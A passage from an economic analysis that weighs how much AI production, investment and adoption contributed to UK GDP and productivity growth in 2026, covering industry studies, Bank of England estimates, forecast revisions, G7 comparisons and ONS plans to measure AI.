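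Data centres also have unusually high output per hour because they rely mostly on machines and employ few people. A new one can raise national productivity even if no worker does a job any faster. The gain is real, but it comes from investment in equipment and sales of computing power, so it is evidence of AI sales rather than AI use. Aubrey doubted whether the growth could last, given how much electricity data centres need. In tests with National Grid, Nebius's centre cut its power use by 40% while continuing its most important AI work, which suggests that supply at peak times may be less of a limit than it seems.

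### Industries that use AI

If AI use were raising productivity, industries with more AI users should have improved more than others. Batten tested this by plotting the change in each industry's contribution to productivity growth against the share of its firms that used AI by December 2025. The line that best fitted the points was

change in contribution = 0.105 × percentage of firms using AI − 1.39.

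The contributions are probably in hundredths of a percentage point, because otherwise the line would predict changes far larger than the change in computer programming. If so, the line predicts that an industry where 40% of firms used AI would improve its contribution by about 0.01 percentage points a year more than one where 30% did.

The relationship between AI adoption and productivity is weak. The p-value is 0.065, which means if the two had no connection, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in 15. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in 20. The R-squared is 0.10, so differences in adoption account for only a tenth of the variation in productivity between industries. These two figures imply the chart contains about 34 industries, and with so few, one or two unusual ones could change the slope a good deal.

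Computer programming both makes AI and is one of its heaviest users, so rising AI sales could contribute to the association between AI use and productivity growth even if AI had not helped any other industry. A fast-growing industry may also have more money to spend on AI, in which case growth would be causing adoption. Batten called the association tentative and did not claim that AI had caused the improvement.

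McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* reached a more negative conclusion. It found that industries where AI can do relatively little of the work, particularly retail, wholesale and business support, contributed most to productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Industries highly exposed to AI together added only about 0.2 percentage points. Information and communication and professional services did well, but finance reduced the total.

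| | Batten | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Recent period | 2023–25 | Year to third quarter of 2025 |
| Earlier period | 2010–19 | Fourth quarter of 2014 to fourth quarter of 2019 |
| Measure of AI | Share of firms using it | How exposed the industry's work is to it |
| Measure of improvement | Change in the industry's contribution to national productivity growth | Change in the industry's own productivity growth |
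| Result | Weak positive association | No meaningful correlation |

McKinsey's measure of improvement is better than Batten's because it does not depend on an industry's size. An industry's contribution does depend on its size, so a small improvement in a huge industry can outweigh a large improvement in a small one. Batten's measure of AI is better than McKinsey's because it counts firms that have adopted AI, whereas an industry can be highly exposed to AI and hardly use it. Neither study used both of the better measures.

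McKinsey's choice of year is a problem because productivity growth varies with the end date and the method. On the old survey, output per hour grew by 1.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 but fell by 0.5% in the year to the fourth quarter. The new method gives growth of 4.1% and 1.6% for the same two 12-month periods. A ranking of industries based on one year could easily change when the ONS publishes the new industry figures, although McKinsey found a similarly mixed pattern over other periods.

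The telecoms price index also affects McKinsey's comparison of productivity growth in information and communication, which was 4.6% in the year it chose and 6.5% before the pandemic. The earlier rate includes the rapid measured gains in telecoms. Without them, the industry's recent growth might not look like a slowdown, and Batten's figures for computer programming suggest that it would be an improvement.

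Many financial firms use AI, yet both studies found that the industry reduced productivity growth, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is already raising productivity. Batten suggested that the industry's output may be badly measured, or that other problems were hiding the benefits of AI. The industry certainly had other problems, since its output fell by 8.3% over 2023 and 2024, according to Pittaway and Hunsaker. A fall of that size would hide a gain of one or two per cent from AI.

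McKinsey argues that AI saves time but firms often fail to turn that time into output, which it calls "leakage". In one controlled study it cites, software developers with an AI assistant finished about 26% more tasks. In an ordinary company, a developer may spend the saved hours on less useful work, or a customer service team may be too small to do without one person. McKinsey also argues that official figures do not always capture improvements in quality. These are plausible reasons for a small effect, but the effect could also be small because AI did little to begin with, and McKinsey did not measure how much was lost at each stage.

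Writing separately in November 2026, Allas found that industries producing AI-related goods and services had contributed significantly to GDP growth over the past year, but that there was little evidence so far of AI raising productivity across the economy. Her findings are consistent with Batten's results for computer programming and McKinsey's for other industries.

### Administrative and support services

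The two studies differ most on administrative and support services, which contributed most to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026. These services were the second-largest contributor to productivity growth in Batten's recent period, and Batten thought AI might be part of the reason, because much of the work in business services is highly exposed to automation. McKinsey treated business support as an industry with low exposure and counted its growth as evidence against an AI effect.

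Much of the disagreement comes from the range of businesses in the group. Batten found that office administration and business services had improved most within it, after holding productivity back in the 2010s. McKinsey described business support as temporary staffing, cleaning and facilities management. AI can answer customers' emails, but it cannot yet do much cleaning.

| Part of administrative and support services | Typical work | How AI could raise output per hour |
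|---|---|---|
| Office administration and business services | Call centres, document preparation, debt collection, events | Answering customers, drafting and sorting documents |
| Employment agencies | Finding and supplying temporary staff | Matching candidates to jobs |
| Cleaning and building services | Cleaning, caretaking, gardening | Little, apart from scheduling |
| Rental and leasing | Cars, machinery, intellectual property | Little, apart from pricing and paperwork |

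Batten's reading is the more convincing of the two for 2023–25 because it separates office work from cleaning. But office administration and business services includes both call centres that use AI to deal with more customers and companies that organise trade fairs, and trade fairs were still recovering from the pandemic in 2023. The industry figures do not show which kind of firm improved.

Batten's explanation is hard to apply to the third quarter of 2026, when the group's growth came mainly from leasing. A leasing company can rent out more cars without employing many more people, so its output per hour may rise sharply when demand is strong. In a table of productivity by industry, this rise looks like an effect of AI, because renting out more cars and using AI both raise output without adding hours.

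### Separating AI from other causes

The study that comes closest to covering the third quarter, by Pittaway and Hunsaker of the Resolution Foundation think tank, runs to June 2026. They counted workers using tax records instead of the survey and found that output per hour grew by 1.1% a year over the latest two years, after falling by 0.7% a year over the previous two. Productivity growth in 12 of 19 industries contributed to the increase. Information and communication contributed most, at 0.5 percentage points a year, but it had already contributed 0.4 points a year in 2016–19.

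About three quarters of the improvement came from slower growth in hours, and a quarter from faster growth in GDP. AI could have caused some of the slowdown in hours if firms used it instead of replacing staff who left. But these figures fit poorly with the idea that AI use has been driving GDP growth, which would require firms to produce more.

Pittaway and Hunsaker tested several other explanations:

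- Productivity can rise in a weak job market because firms tend to lose their least productive workers first. Past patterns suggest that this accounts for 0.3 points of the improvement, or about a sixth.
- Workers might have moved into more productive industries, but such moves had almost no effect.
- Firms might have cut low-paid jobs after the government raised the minimum wage and employers' taxes in April 2025. In the year to that month, jobs grew by 3.4% in occupations with below-median pay and by 1.4% in those above it.
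- Workers might have had more equipment, but total investment was 19% of GDP in both 2023 and 2025.

They concluded that workers were producing more for reasons nobody had yet identified, and that it was too early to credit AI. The evidence on low-paid jobs is the weakest part of their case because it ends in the month the new costs took effect.

Industry data also cannot rule out Du's suggestion that productivity rose because workers moved from weaker firms to stronger ones in the same industry. If a struggling restaurant closes and a busier one hires its staff, output per worker in hospitality goes up even though neither restaurant has improved. Industry figures record this as growth within hospitality, just as they would if the busier restaurant had used AI to plan its shifts. Such moves may have been common, since 14% of UK firms closed in 2024 and new firms made up only 12.6%.

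City economists have been divided too. In *UK productivity showing sustained improvement, economists say* (Reuters, 2026), Bruna Skarica of Morgan Stanley said private-sector productivity was growing by 1.8% a year. She expected the improvement to last, partly because Britain relies on services that could benefit from AI. Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics questioned whether it would, because AI had so far had little effect on staffing.

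Researchers could better estimate AI's effect on productivity by following individual firms before and after they adopt it. Suppose output per hour grows by 4% a year at firms using AI and by 2% at similar firms that do not. If it was already growing one percentage point faster at the first group before they adopted AI, perhaps because they had better managers, AI can account for only one point of the two-point gap. A study would also need to record how much each firm used AI, not only whether it did.

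Even a good study of this kind would not directly measure AI's contribution to GDP. A law firm that uses AI to win clients from its rivals becomes more productive, but the country gains much less if the rivals lose the same amount of work. Researchers would have to check whether the industry's total output rose. The ONS holds data on firms' output, jobs, openings and closures, and its fortnightly business survey asks about AI, so researchers could start by linking these records.

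Only national productivity figures exist for the third quarter. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, mention a suggestion in the *Financial Times* that AI adoption partly explains the quarter's growth, but their productivity data are not broken down by industry. The national figures allow only a rough comparison. Output per hour grew by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter, 1.2 points faster than the revised average for 2009–19. If AI adds 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, as the Bank of England estimates, it would account for at most a sixth of the difference. In the year to the second quarter, productivity grew by 1.7%, and AI would account for between a quarter and a half of the difference from the same average.

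## How growth compared with forecasts and with other countries

The UK economy grew faster in 2026 than most forecasters had expected, and in the third quarter it grew faster than every other G7 country with published figures except the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026), Bailey said AI investment helped explain why activity had held up better than expected, but he did not estimate its effect.

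To measure AI's effect on growth, economists would need to know how fast the UK would have grown without it. Since nobody can observe this, they compare actual growth with an earlier forecast or with growth in a similar country. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. Forecasters can be wrong about energy prices or household saving as well as about AI, and some forecasts already allow for AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, adds gains from AI to its main forecasts gradually, as evidence of them appears (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*). Other countries also use AI, so their growth doesn't show how the UK would have grown without it.

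### Forecasts for 2026

The table shows how forecasts for UK growth in 2026 changed. The Bank of England's February figure comes from Sledge's *Bank of England cuts UK growth outlook to 0.9 per cent* (2026), and its later figures from the Bank's November report. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the forecasts that the government uses for its Budgets. Its first two figures come from AJ Bell's *OBR lowers GDP outlook and sees CPI on target in 2026*, and its October figure from Abdulla and Milliken. The other sources are Eastern Eye's *IMF upgrades UK growth forecast as global outlook holds firm* and Business Matters' *OECD raises UK growth forecast to 1.1 per cent for 2026* (2026). The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries.

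| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OBR | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Bank of England | 0.9% |
| March 2026 | OBR | 1.1% |
| July 2026 | Bank of England | 1.1% |
| July 2026 | IMF | 1.0% |
| September 2026 | OECD | 1.1% |
| October 2026 | OBR | 1.2% |
| November 2026 | Bank of England | 1.6% |

Growth of 1.6% would be 0.7 percentage points above the Bank's February forecast, but only 0.2 points above the OBR's forecast from November 2025. Both forecasts predate the war in the Middle East, which raised energy prices and should have slowed growth.

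The latest OBR and Bank forecasts differ mostly because of timing. According to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the OBR finished the main part of its economic forecast on 8 September, seven weeks before the Budget. That was too early to include the ONS's revisions of 30 September or the August GDP figures, both of which the Bank could use.

### Surprises and revisions

Annual growth, like quarterly growth, compares average output in one period with the average in the period before. Growth in the third quarter raises output in only two of the year's four quarters, so only half of it counts towards annual growth. For growth in the second quarter, the share is three-quarters. These weights can be used to work out roughly why the Bank of England raised its forecast for annual growth from 1.1% in July to 1.6% in November. The fourth-quarter figures are inferred from the Bank's forecasts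 for growth over the whole of 2026.

| What changed after July | Effect on growth in 2026 (points) |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter growth of 0.7% instead of 0.1% | 0.30 |
| First estimate of second-quarter growth of 0.4% instead of 0.3% | 0.08 |
| Revision of second-quarter growth from 0.4% to 0.5% | 0.08 |
| Revisions to growth in 2025 | −0.08 |
| Forecast fourth-quarter growth of about 0.4% instead of 0.2% | 0.05 |
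| Total | 0.43 |

The total is slightly below the 0.5-point upgrade because the published figures are rounded. The revisions roughly cancel out, so nearly all of the upgrade came from faster growth than the Bank had expected, mainly in the third quarter. The ONS also raised the level of GDP by 0.5%, but most of that came from stronger growth between 2010 and 2019, which has almost no effect on growth in 2026.

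By 12 November, however, the 0.7% was no longer a surprise. It matched the forecast in a Reuters poll, and the Bank had predicted it a week earlier. Monthly data had already shown growth of 0.7% in the three months to August. Economists who have most of a quarter's data can predict its growth quite well without knowing what caused it.

The Bank was less accurate about household and business spending. It expected household consumption to grow by 0.4% in the third quarter and business investment by about 1%. The ONS's first estimates were 0.6% for consumption and 0.4% for investment.

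For the whole of 2026, investment looks more important. In July the Bank expected business investment to fall by 1.5% over the year, and in August the consultancy EY (2026) forecast a fall of 0.7%. In November the Bank expected a rise of 4.3%. Business investment is about 10% of GDP, so the Bank's 5.8-point change would add about 0.6 points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. That is more than the whole upgrade to its GDP forecast. The Bank also raised its forecast for export growth from 2.4% to 3.6%, but it raised its forecast for imports and lowered its forecast for government spending.

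Some of the change in the investment forecast probably reflects the ONS's 2.1% upward revision to business investment in the first quarter. If investment stayed that much higher for the rest of the year, and the 2025 figures did not change, the revision would account for about two of the 5.8 percentage points. The rest would still be a large surprise, and AI may partly explain it.

### What the Bank of England attributes to AI

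The Bank of England estimated that "novel AI-related activity" accounted for just under a fifth of GDP growth since the start of 2026. This is the most specific official estimate of AI's role in recent growth. The estimate covers output in industries that sell AI, not spending on AI. The Bank also said that AI investment was supporting demand, but it did not quantify the effect.

The Bank's staff made the estimate by adding together the output of computer programming and consultancy (SIC 62), information services (SIC 63) and publishing (SIC 58), which includes some software. They then subtracted the growth they would have expected from the longer-run expansion of technology businesses, and treated the remainder as new AI activity. The Bank acknowledged that some of these industries' output is unrelated to AI.

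The answer, like the earlier range for computer programming, depends heavily on what counts as normal growth. The Bank's explanation does not include the rate it used.

The estimate is for 2026 so far, and the Bank made it before the full third-quarter figures came out. If the same share applied to the third quarter, AI would have added about 0.13 points to the 0.7% growth. That looks a little high because all three industries belong to information and communication, which added only about 0.14 points before any deduction for normal growth. AI could have added 0.13 points after that deduction only if normal growth was very slow or if telecoms, broadcasting and film shrank.

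The Bank's estimate leaves out AI research laboratories, makers of computer hardware and firms that became more productive by using AI. The Bank thought these productivity gains were still small, and that most of AI's contribution so far had come from developing and installing the technology.

Bailey said AI investment had supported business services. Services sold mainly to businesses contributed 0.6 of the 0.7 percentage points of growth in the three months to August. But that group is much wider than the three industries in the Bank's AI estimate, and its growth does not measure AI's effect.

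In December, EY (2026) forecast growth of 1.6% for 2026 and attributed 53% of it, or about 0.85 points, to sectors that were rapidly adopting AI. The Bank's share would give about 0.3 points if it held for the full year. The two figures measure different things, because EY's covers all the growth in those sectors, whatever caused it. If a law firm starts using AI and also wins a large client because a rival has closed, the fees from that client count towards the 53%.

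### Energy prices, interest rates and the Budget

The Bank of England named several other reasons for the economy's strength in 2026, and some forces holding it back. Oil averaged $108 a barrel in the three weeks to 27 October, about 70% more than before the conflict between the United States and Iran. The Bank thought this had reduced UK output only modestly so far, because households and firms have become better at using less energy when prices rise. It expected the effect to grow to about 0.25% of GDP by the middle of 2027. Forecasters who had expected more damage from the conflict would have been too pessimistic about growth even if AI had contributed nothing.

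The interest rate rises of 2021 to 2023 were having less effect on the economy, perhaps sooner than the Bank had expected, which would have helped growth. But mortgage rates rose again after the war began, which would have slowed it, and mortgage approvals for house purchases fell by 8% in the third quarter. The Bank raised its own rate from 3.75% to 4% in November, too late to affect the quarter.

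The Budget of 28 October also came too late to affect third-quarter growth. The Bank expected the Budget's measures to add about 0.1% to demand in the 2026–27 financial year and to reduce it slightly by 2029–30. Government policy was already restraining growth, as annual borrowing had fallen from 5.4% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025 to 4.1% a year later.

Household saving may have mattered more than any of these. The Bank expected the share of income that households save to fall by a little over two percentage points during 2026. Household income is roughly 64% of GDP, so a two-point fall would add spending worth about 1.3% of GDP, before subtracting imports. This is several times the Bank's estimate for AI, although much of the extra spending only made up for higher prices. The two effects can also overlap, for example if a family draws on its savings for a holiday and the travel company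 spends some of the money on AI software.

Stronger growth abroad helped as well. The UK's trading partners grew by an estimated 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, 0.3 percentage points more than the Bank had expected in July. The Bank attributed this partly to AI investment in the United States and exports of AI equipment from Asia. AI could therefore have raised UK growth in a way the Bank's estimate of a fifth does not capture. For example, a British company that sells measuring instruments to a chipmaker in Taiwan benefits from the AI boom even if it neither sells nor uses AI. There is little sign of this in the third-quarter trade figures, though. Goods exports grew by 2.2%, which the ONS attributed mainly to fuels, miscellaneous manufactures and goods it could not classify.

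The Bank expected GDP growth to slow to 1.0% during 2027, because household incomes would fall and most of the support for growth other than AI would fade. It thought the boost from AI might last longer. If the Bank had believed AI was the main cause of growth in 2026, it would have had less reason to expect such a sharp slowdown.

### The IMF's estimates of long-run gains

The July 2026 IMF paper by Bellon and colleagues examines how much AI could eventually add to UK output. Its model divides the economy's work into tasks that either people or machines can do. A firm gives a task to AI when that becomes cheaper than paying someone to do it. As AI gets cheaper, firms hand over more tasks, output rises, and firms invest in more computing power.

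The results depend on three main assumptions:

- AI eventually raises the share of national income that goes to owners of capital by about 10 percentage points. Earlier automation had a similar effect in the UK between 1980 and 2014, but the model assumes AI takes 17 years instead of 34.
- Using AI for a task cuts its cost by 27%, the average from experiments with workers.
- The price of AI keeps falling fast, and AI companies pass some of the savings on to customers.

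The table shows the gains compared with the year before AI arrives. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Output | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Output, if foreign AI costs firms 25% more | 0.5% | – |

Output rises by much more than productivity because firms invest in equipment and computing services. Bellon and colleagues acknowledged that the output figures may be too high for the UK, since firms will buy some of those services from abroad. They also found that clearer regulation and more AI specialists could together increase the output gains by two thirds.

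These estimates are of very little use for assessing the third quarter of 2026, because the model's years start from the introduction of AI and don't correspond to calendar dates. Spreading the five-year output gain evenly would give about 0.16 percentage points a quarter, but the model's gains are larger in later years. Bellon and colleagues described their results as an illustration of what different policies could achieve, not as a forecast.

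Estimates from other studies vary too widely to narrow down AI's contribution. In the studies that Bellon and colleagues reviewed, the estimated gain in total factor productivity from AI ranges from less than 1% to 35% over a decade, or about 0.02% to 0.75% a quarter. On these estimates, AI would account for anywhere from almost none to all of the third quarter's growth.

### The UK and the rest of the G7

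The table uses the growth rates that the ONS published for the G7, a group of seven large, rich economies. Japan had not yet published its third-quarter figure. The last two columns combine the quarterly rates.

| Country | Third quarter of 2026 | First three quarters of 2026 | Since the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| United Kingdom | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
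| Canada | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Germany | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Italy | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| France | −0.1% | −0.3% | 0.8% |

The UK economy grew almost as fast as the US economy in 2026, but it has grown much less since the end of 2024. Most of that gap opened in the middle of 2025, when the US economy grew by 1.0% in each of two quarters and the UK economy hardly grew. Comparing only the latest quarter therefore understates the difference between the two countries.

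On the Bank's estimate, AI added too little to explain the gap in growth between the UK and its European neighbours. In the first three quarters of 2026, the UK grew by an average of 0.6% a quarter, and Germany, France and Italy by an average of about 0.1%. If AI supplied a fifth of UK growth, it added about 0.1 points a quarter. Even if AI added nothing in the other three countries, that would leave about 0.4 points of the 0.5-point gap unexplained.

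Differences in AI use probably don't explain why growth differed between countries. By the middle of 2025, 34% of UK businesses were using AI, compared with an average of 37% in the European Union and 36% in the United States, according to Bellon and colleagues. These figures don't measure how well firms use AI, and British firms may benefit more from it because so many of them provide office-based services. But if using AI were enough to produce growth of 0.7% in a quarter, France and Italy should have grown faster than they did.

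### AI investment in the United States and the UK

The growth rates in the table do not show how much of US growth came from AI, although the United States is the usual example of an economy that AI investment has lifted. Estimates of AI's contribution also vary depending on whether they subtract imported equipment.

In an invented example, companies in each of two countries increase their AI spending by 0.4% of GDP in one quarter. Before subtracting imports, AI investment contributes 0.4 percentage points to growth in both. After subtracting imports, it contributes 0.24 points in the first country, where 60% of the money pays for domestic work, and 0.12 points in the second, where only 31% does, as in the earlier example of a data centre in Slough.

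The UK is probably more like the second country. Bellon and colleagues pointed out that the UK relies on a small number of foreign suppliers for the most advanced AI. When a British company rents computing power from an American data centre or pays for an American model, the purchase counts as a UK import and a US export. American companies also design many of the chips that data centres use, and earn money from them wherever they are made.

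Unlike in the US, the evidence for an AI effect in the UK comes mainly from the sales of software and consultancy firms. A boom in data centre spending like the American one cannot be the main reason the UK grew by 0.7% in the third quarter, because business investment added too little to growth.

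## Possible revisions and the ONS plan to measure AI

The ONS will probably revise the 0.7% growth figure several times over the next three years. Past revisions suggest a change of a few tenths of a percentage point, so the economy very likely grew in the third quarter of 2026. Estimates for single industries change more than the total, which makes the part of growth linked to AI less certain than the headline figure. The ONS is planning a separate account of AI, but it will have to decide how to treat models that British staff develop and foreign companies own.

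### How large past revisions have been

Since 2000, the ONS's first estimate of quarterly growth has differed from its final estimate, published three years later, by an average of 0.27 percentage points in either direction. The final estimates have been 0.08 points higher on average.

Both averages come from the same revisions. Suppose the ONS revises growth in four quarters by +0.4, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1 points. Without the signs, the changes add up to 1.0, an average of 0.25. This is the mean absolute revision, and it measures how far estimates move. With the signs, they add up to 0.4, an average of 0.1. This is the mean revision, which measures whether first estimates tend to be too low or too high. (The ONS gave the mean absolute revision as 0.24 points in September 2026, but both the ONS (2026) bulletin of August and the November one gave 0.27.)

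A revision of average size would change the 0.7% to about 0.4% or 1.0%. There is little reason to expect an increase rather than a decrease. Adding the mean revision since 2000 would give 0.8%, but Walton and Dey-Chowdhury (2026) explain in *Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy in producing our best estimates* that this mean is not significantly different from zero, so it could be due to chance.

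Many revisions are larger than the average of 0.27 points, so the range from 0.4% to 1.0% is not a confidence interval. If revisions followed a bell curve centred on zero, more than four in ten would be larger than the average, and a range containing 95% of final estimates would run from about zero to 1.4%.

Even that wider range is only a rough guide, because the largest revisions cluster around economic crises. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury of the ONS looked at recessions and recoveries separately from other quarters.

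| Quarters since 2000 | Mean revision (points) | Mean absolute revision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recessions and recoveries | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All other quarters | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Only quarters up to the end of 2022 have a final estimate. Recessions and recoveries make up 29 of those 92 quarters and raise the overall average revision considerably. The third quarter of 2026 was not part of a recession or recovery, so 0.2 points is the better guide to its likely revision. A revision of that size would put growth at 0.5% or 0.9%.

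Walton and Dey-Chowdhury warn against assuming that future revisions will resemble past ones. The ONS has changed its methods and data, and its early estimates rely on assumptions that are more likely to fail when the economy is changing quickly. A boom in AI could make those assumptions fail for the software industry even when the rest of the economy is stable.

### Growth in the second quarter of 2025

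The ONS first estimated that GDP grew by 0.3% in the second quarter of 2025, but it now estimates that there was no growth.

| When the ONS published the estimate | Growth in the second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| August to November 2025 | 0.3% |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.2% |
| May 2026 | 0.1% |
| June to August 2026 | 0.2% |
| September and November 2026 | 0.0% |

The ONS said the June figure followed a review of seasonal adjustment and the arrival of new VAT records. In September, all three ways of measuring GDP showed weaker growth than before. The ONS lowered its estimates for professional services, education, exports, company profits and taxes less subsidies. In August 2025, an economist could have given a sensible explanation for the 0.3% growth that revisions removed a year later.

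The longer trend changed much less. In September, the ONS raised its estimate of total growth between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 from 1.9% to 2.0%. Many of the revisions moved growth from one quarter to another. In May 2026, for example, the ONS took 0.1 percentage points off growth in each of the first two quarters of 2025 and added 0.1 points to each of the last two. The 1.9% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 is therefore probably more reliable than the 0.7% for the quarter alone.

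### What later data will add

The next release of the third-quarter figures is due on 22 December, according to EconoTimes. By then the ONS should have more late replies to its monthly survey. VAT records enter the figures about six months after a quarter ends, so the third-quarter records should be included around March 2027.

Annual surveys take longer, but they show what firms spent on inputs, which the first estimate assumes to be a fixed share of output. Statisticians then compare the supply of 112 product groups with how people and firms used them. The ONS completed this step for 2024 in its 2026 annual revision, so it should complete it for 2026 in 2028.

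These surveys can change the figures in either direction. Energy and other inputs became much more expensive in 2022, and firms used them more sparingly than the ONS had assumed, so it raised its estimate of GDP growth that year once it had the annual data. In wholesale and retail, the ONS found that purchases had grown faster than output in 2024, so it revised the industry's growth that year from −0.3% to −3.6%, according to the ONS's *Blue Book 2026* (2026) analysis of industries. It also cut its estimate of growth in professional services in 2024 from 2.4% to 0.5%, because sales had grown less than it first thought. Increases elsewhere outweighed these cuts, and the ONS revised growth of the whole economy that year up by 0.1 points, to 1.1%.

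A revision to computer programming's growth could therefore change estimates of AI's contribution substantially while barely changing GDP growth. If the ONS revised the industry's third-quarter growth from 4.4% to 2.4%, GDP growth would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, but the industry's contribution would fall by almost half, from 0.15 points to 0.08. The ONS has already revised the industry's second-quarter growth from 3.7% to 3.6%.

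The ONS is looking for a faster way to measure inputs. VAT records include what firms buy, but they mix everyday inputs, such as rented computing power, with investment, such as servers. The ONS could remove the investment by linking the records to its survey of capital spending, and then estimate inputs within three months of the end of a quarter. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury expect this would allow corrections nearly two years sooner when the economy suffers a shock. The ONS could also see fairly quickly whether software firms' computing bills were growing faster than their sales.

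### Blue Book 2026 and the software industry

Each year, the ONS revises many years of GDP figures together and publishes them in accounts called the Blue Book. The 2026 revisions entered the headline GDP figures on 30 September. They raised the estimated size of the economy in 2024 by 0.5% in cash terms, according to McLaren's *How the ONS is improving its measure of GDP*. Services rose from 80.4% to 81.2% of the economy that year, and the ONS named information and communication as one of the two biggest contributors to the increase.

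The main cause was the Annual Survey of Goods and Services, which asks service firms what they sell. For example, a consultancy may also sell software, and a retailer may also make food. The ONS now estimates that such sidelines made up 8.4% of all output in 2023, rather than the 6.3% it estimated earlier. It also found that business support firms produced more information and communication services than it had thought, so some AI sales could be in the business support industry too.

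Within information and communication, the ONS made three changes to the growth of individual industries:

- It raised past growth in computer services, the industry that includes computer programming and consultancy.
- It raised past growth in information services.
- It lowered average growth in publishing between 1998 and 2024 by 0.9 points a year, after finding that computer services firms also sell a lot of licensed software.

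The sector became larger but grew slightly more slowly than in the old figures. The revisions affect two comparisons with the recent boom. First, computer programming's implied share of the economy rose from about 3.1% in November 2025 to 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, but some of that rise may come from the new data rather than new business. Second, if the industry normally grew faster than the old figures showed, less of its recent growth is unusual. The unusual part of its third-quarter contribution, estimated at 0.05 to 0.10 points, may therefore be nearer the lower end.

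The changes also depended on a judgement about which figures to trust more. The revenue that software and information firms report is hard to reconcile with what their customers report spending. The ONS gave more weight to the firms' figures because the new survey made it more confident in them. That seems reasonable, but the size of these industries is still less certain than that of an industry where sales and spending agree.

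### Whether seasonal adjustment leaves a pattern

UK GDP grew by 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025, by an average of less than 0.1% a quarter over the rest of the year, and by 0.6% again in the first quarter of 2026. This pattern could mean that seasonal adjustment has not removed all the effects of the time of year, a problem statisticians call residual seasonality.

The ONS seasonally adjusts many small series separately and adds the results to get GDP, which can leave a seasonal pattern in the total that is hard to see in any one series. Suppose 100 industries of equal size each have a leftover rise of 0.2% every first quarter and unrelated random movements of about 2%. The random movements hide the rise in any single industry. In the total, they partly cancel out and shrink to about 0.2% (2% ÷ √100), but the leftover rise stays at 0.2%, so it is much easier to notice.

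For this reason, the ONS tests the totals as well as the individual series. It found no statistically significant residual seasonality in them between 1955 and the third quarter of 2026. This is good evidence against a large, long-standing pattern, but a small one that began a few years ago would be hard to detect. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks official statistics, carried out a compliance review of how the ONS treats seasonality in quarterly GDP, and the ONS has published a response.

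The concern is less serious for the third quarter of 2026 than for the first. If seasonal adjustment overstates growth at the start of each year, it understates it later in the year, so true third-quarter growth might be higher than 0.7%. The comparison with the third quarter of 2025 largely avoids the problem because both periods cover the same months.

### The planned account of AI

*Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, published by the ONS in September 2026, sets out how the agency intends to measure AI. A thematic account regroups figures already in the national accounts around one subject. This one would bring together AI activity that now appears under software, cloud services, research and other headings, without changing GDP.

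The ONS intends the account to track investment in AI, its production and its use across the economy. In August, the ONS defined AI as the ability of a computer program, or a system it controls, to recognise, reason, communicate and predict in a way that imitates people. This broad definition clearly covers chatbots, but it might also cover an insurer's model for predicting claims, which could be much older than the current AI boom.

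The ONS has identified several categories of products as relevant to AI and explained why it chose each one. Organising the account by product should help with firms that sell many things, but the ONS would still need to know how much of each product is AI. Suppose it estimates that AI makes up 30% of £100 million in sales of programming services and 40% of £50 million in sales of cloud services. Its estimate of AI sales is then £50 million. If the true share for cloud services is 20%, AI sales are £40 million. Cloud companies may not know the share, because customers can run any software on the machines they rent.

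The September article describes an approach and includes a roadmap for developing the account, but it is not an official statistic. The ONS still has to resolve problems with definitions, data and ownership. New industry codes will not help soon, because the ONS does not plan to use them in the national accounts before Blue Book 2031.

A completed account would give much better figures for AI sales and investment. It could also show what firms spend on using AI, but not how much more they produce because of it. A law firm's £10,000 subscription would appear in the account whether it doubled the firm's output or went unused.

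### What the 2025 international standard changes

Countries calculate GDP using a shared set of rules, the System of National Accounts. The UK still uses the 2008 version, which counts software and research as investment but does not mention AI. The 2025 version covers AI, data and cloud computing. Only the change for data is likely to noticeably increase measured GDP.

The new standard makes AI a distinct asset, according to Coyle and Poquiz, two economists at Cambridge. The ONS already counts AI models as software, so giving them a separate line would mostly make existing investment easier to see. An early proposal from the UN Statistics Division would have included the cost of preparing training data in the value of AI that a firm builds for itself. Most of the 48 respondents to a worldwide consultation supported the proposed definition of AI as a program capable of human-like recognition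 and reasoning, according to the UN Statistics Division's *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts*. About a third thought that making AI more visible had little or no relevance for their economies.

Under the new rules, statisticians will count data as an investment asset. *Data investment in the UK, 2024* shows that the present rules include databases but not the raw data in them. Suppose a retailer has sales of £100 million and spends £60 million on purchases, so its gross value added is £40 million. Some of its staff, who cost £10 million a year, collect and organise customer data. The new rules treat their work as £10 million of extra output that the retailer makes for itself, which raises its gross value added to £50 million.

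Including data in GDP would make GDP larger but would not necessarily make it grow faster. If data investment were 2% of GDP and grew by 3% in a quarter when everything else grew by 0.7%, total growth would be 0.75%. The ONS expects to include data in the coming years, and will revise earlier years at the same time so that the change does not appear as a sudden jump in growth.

The ONS already records cloud services in output, trade and firms' purchases, but it does not separate out those used for AI. Better records of cloud spending would help show whether software firms now spend a larger share of their sales on computing.

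Coyle and Poquiz expect that valuing AI and tracking inputs that cross borders will remain difficult even with better categories. These problems matter particularly in Britain, where foreign companies own some of the laboratories.

### A model developed in Britain and owned abroad

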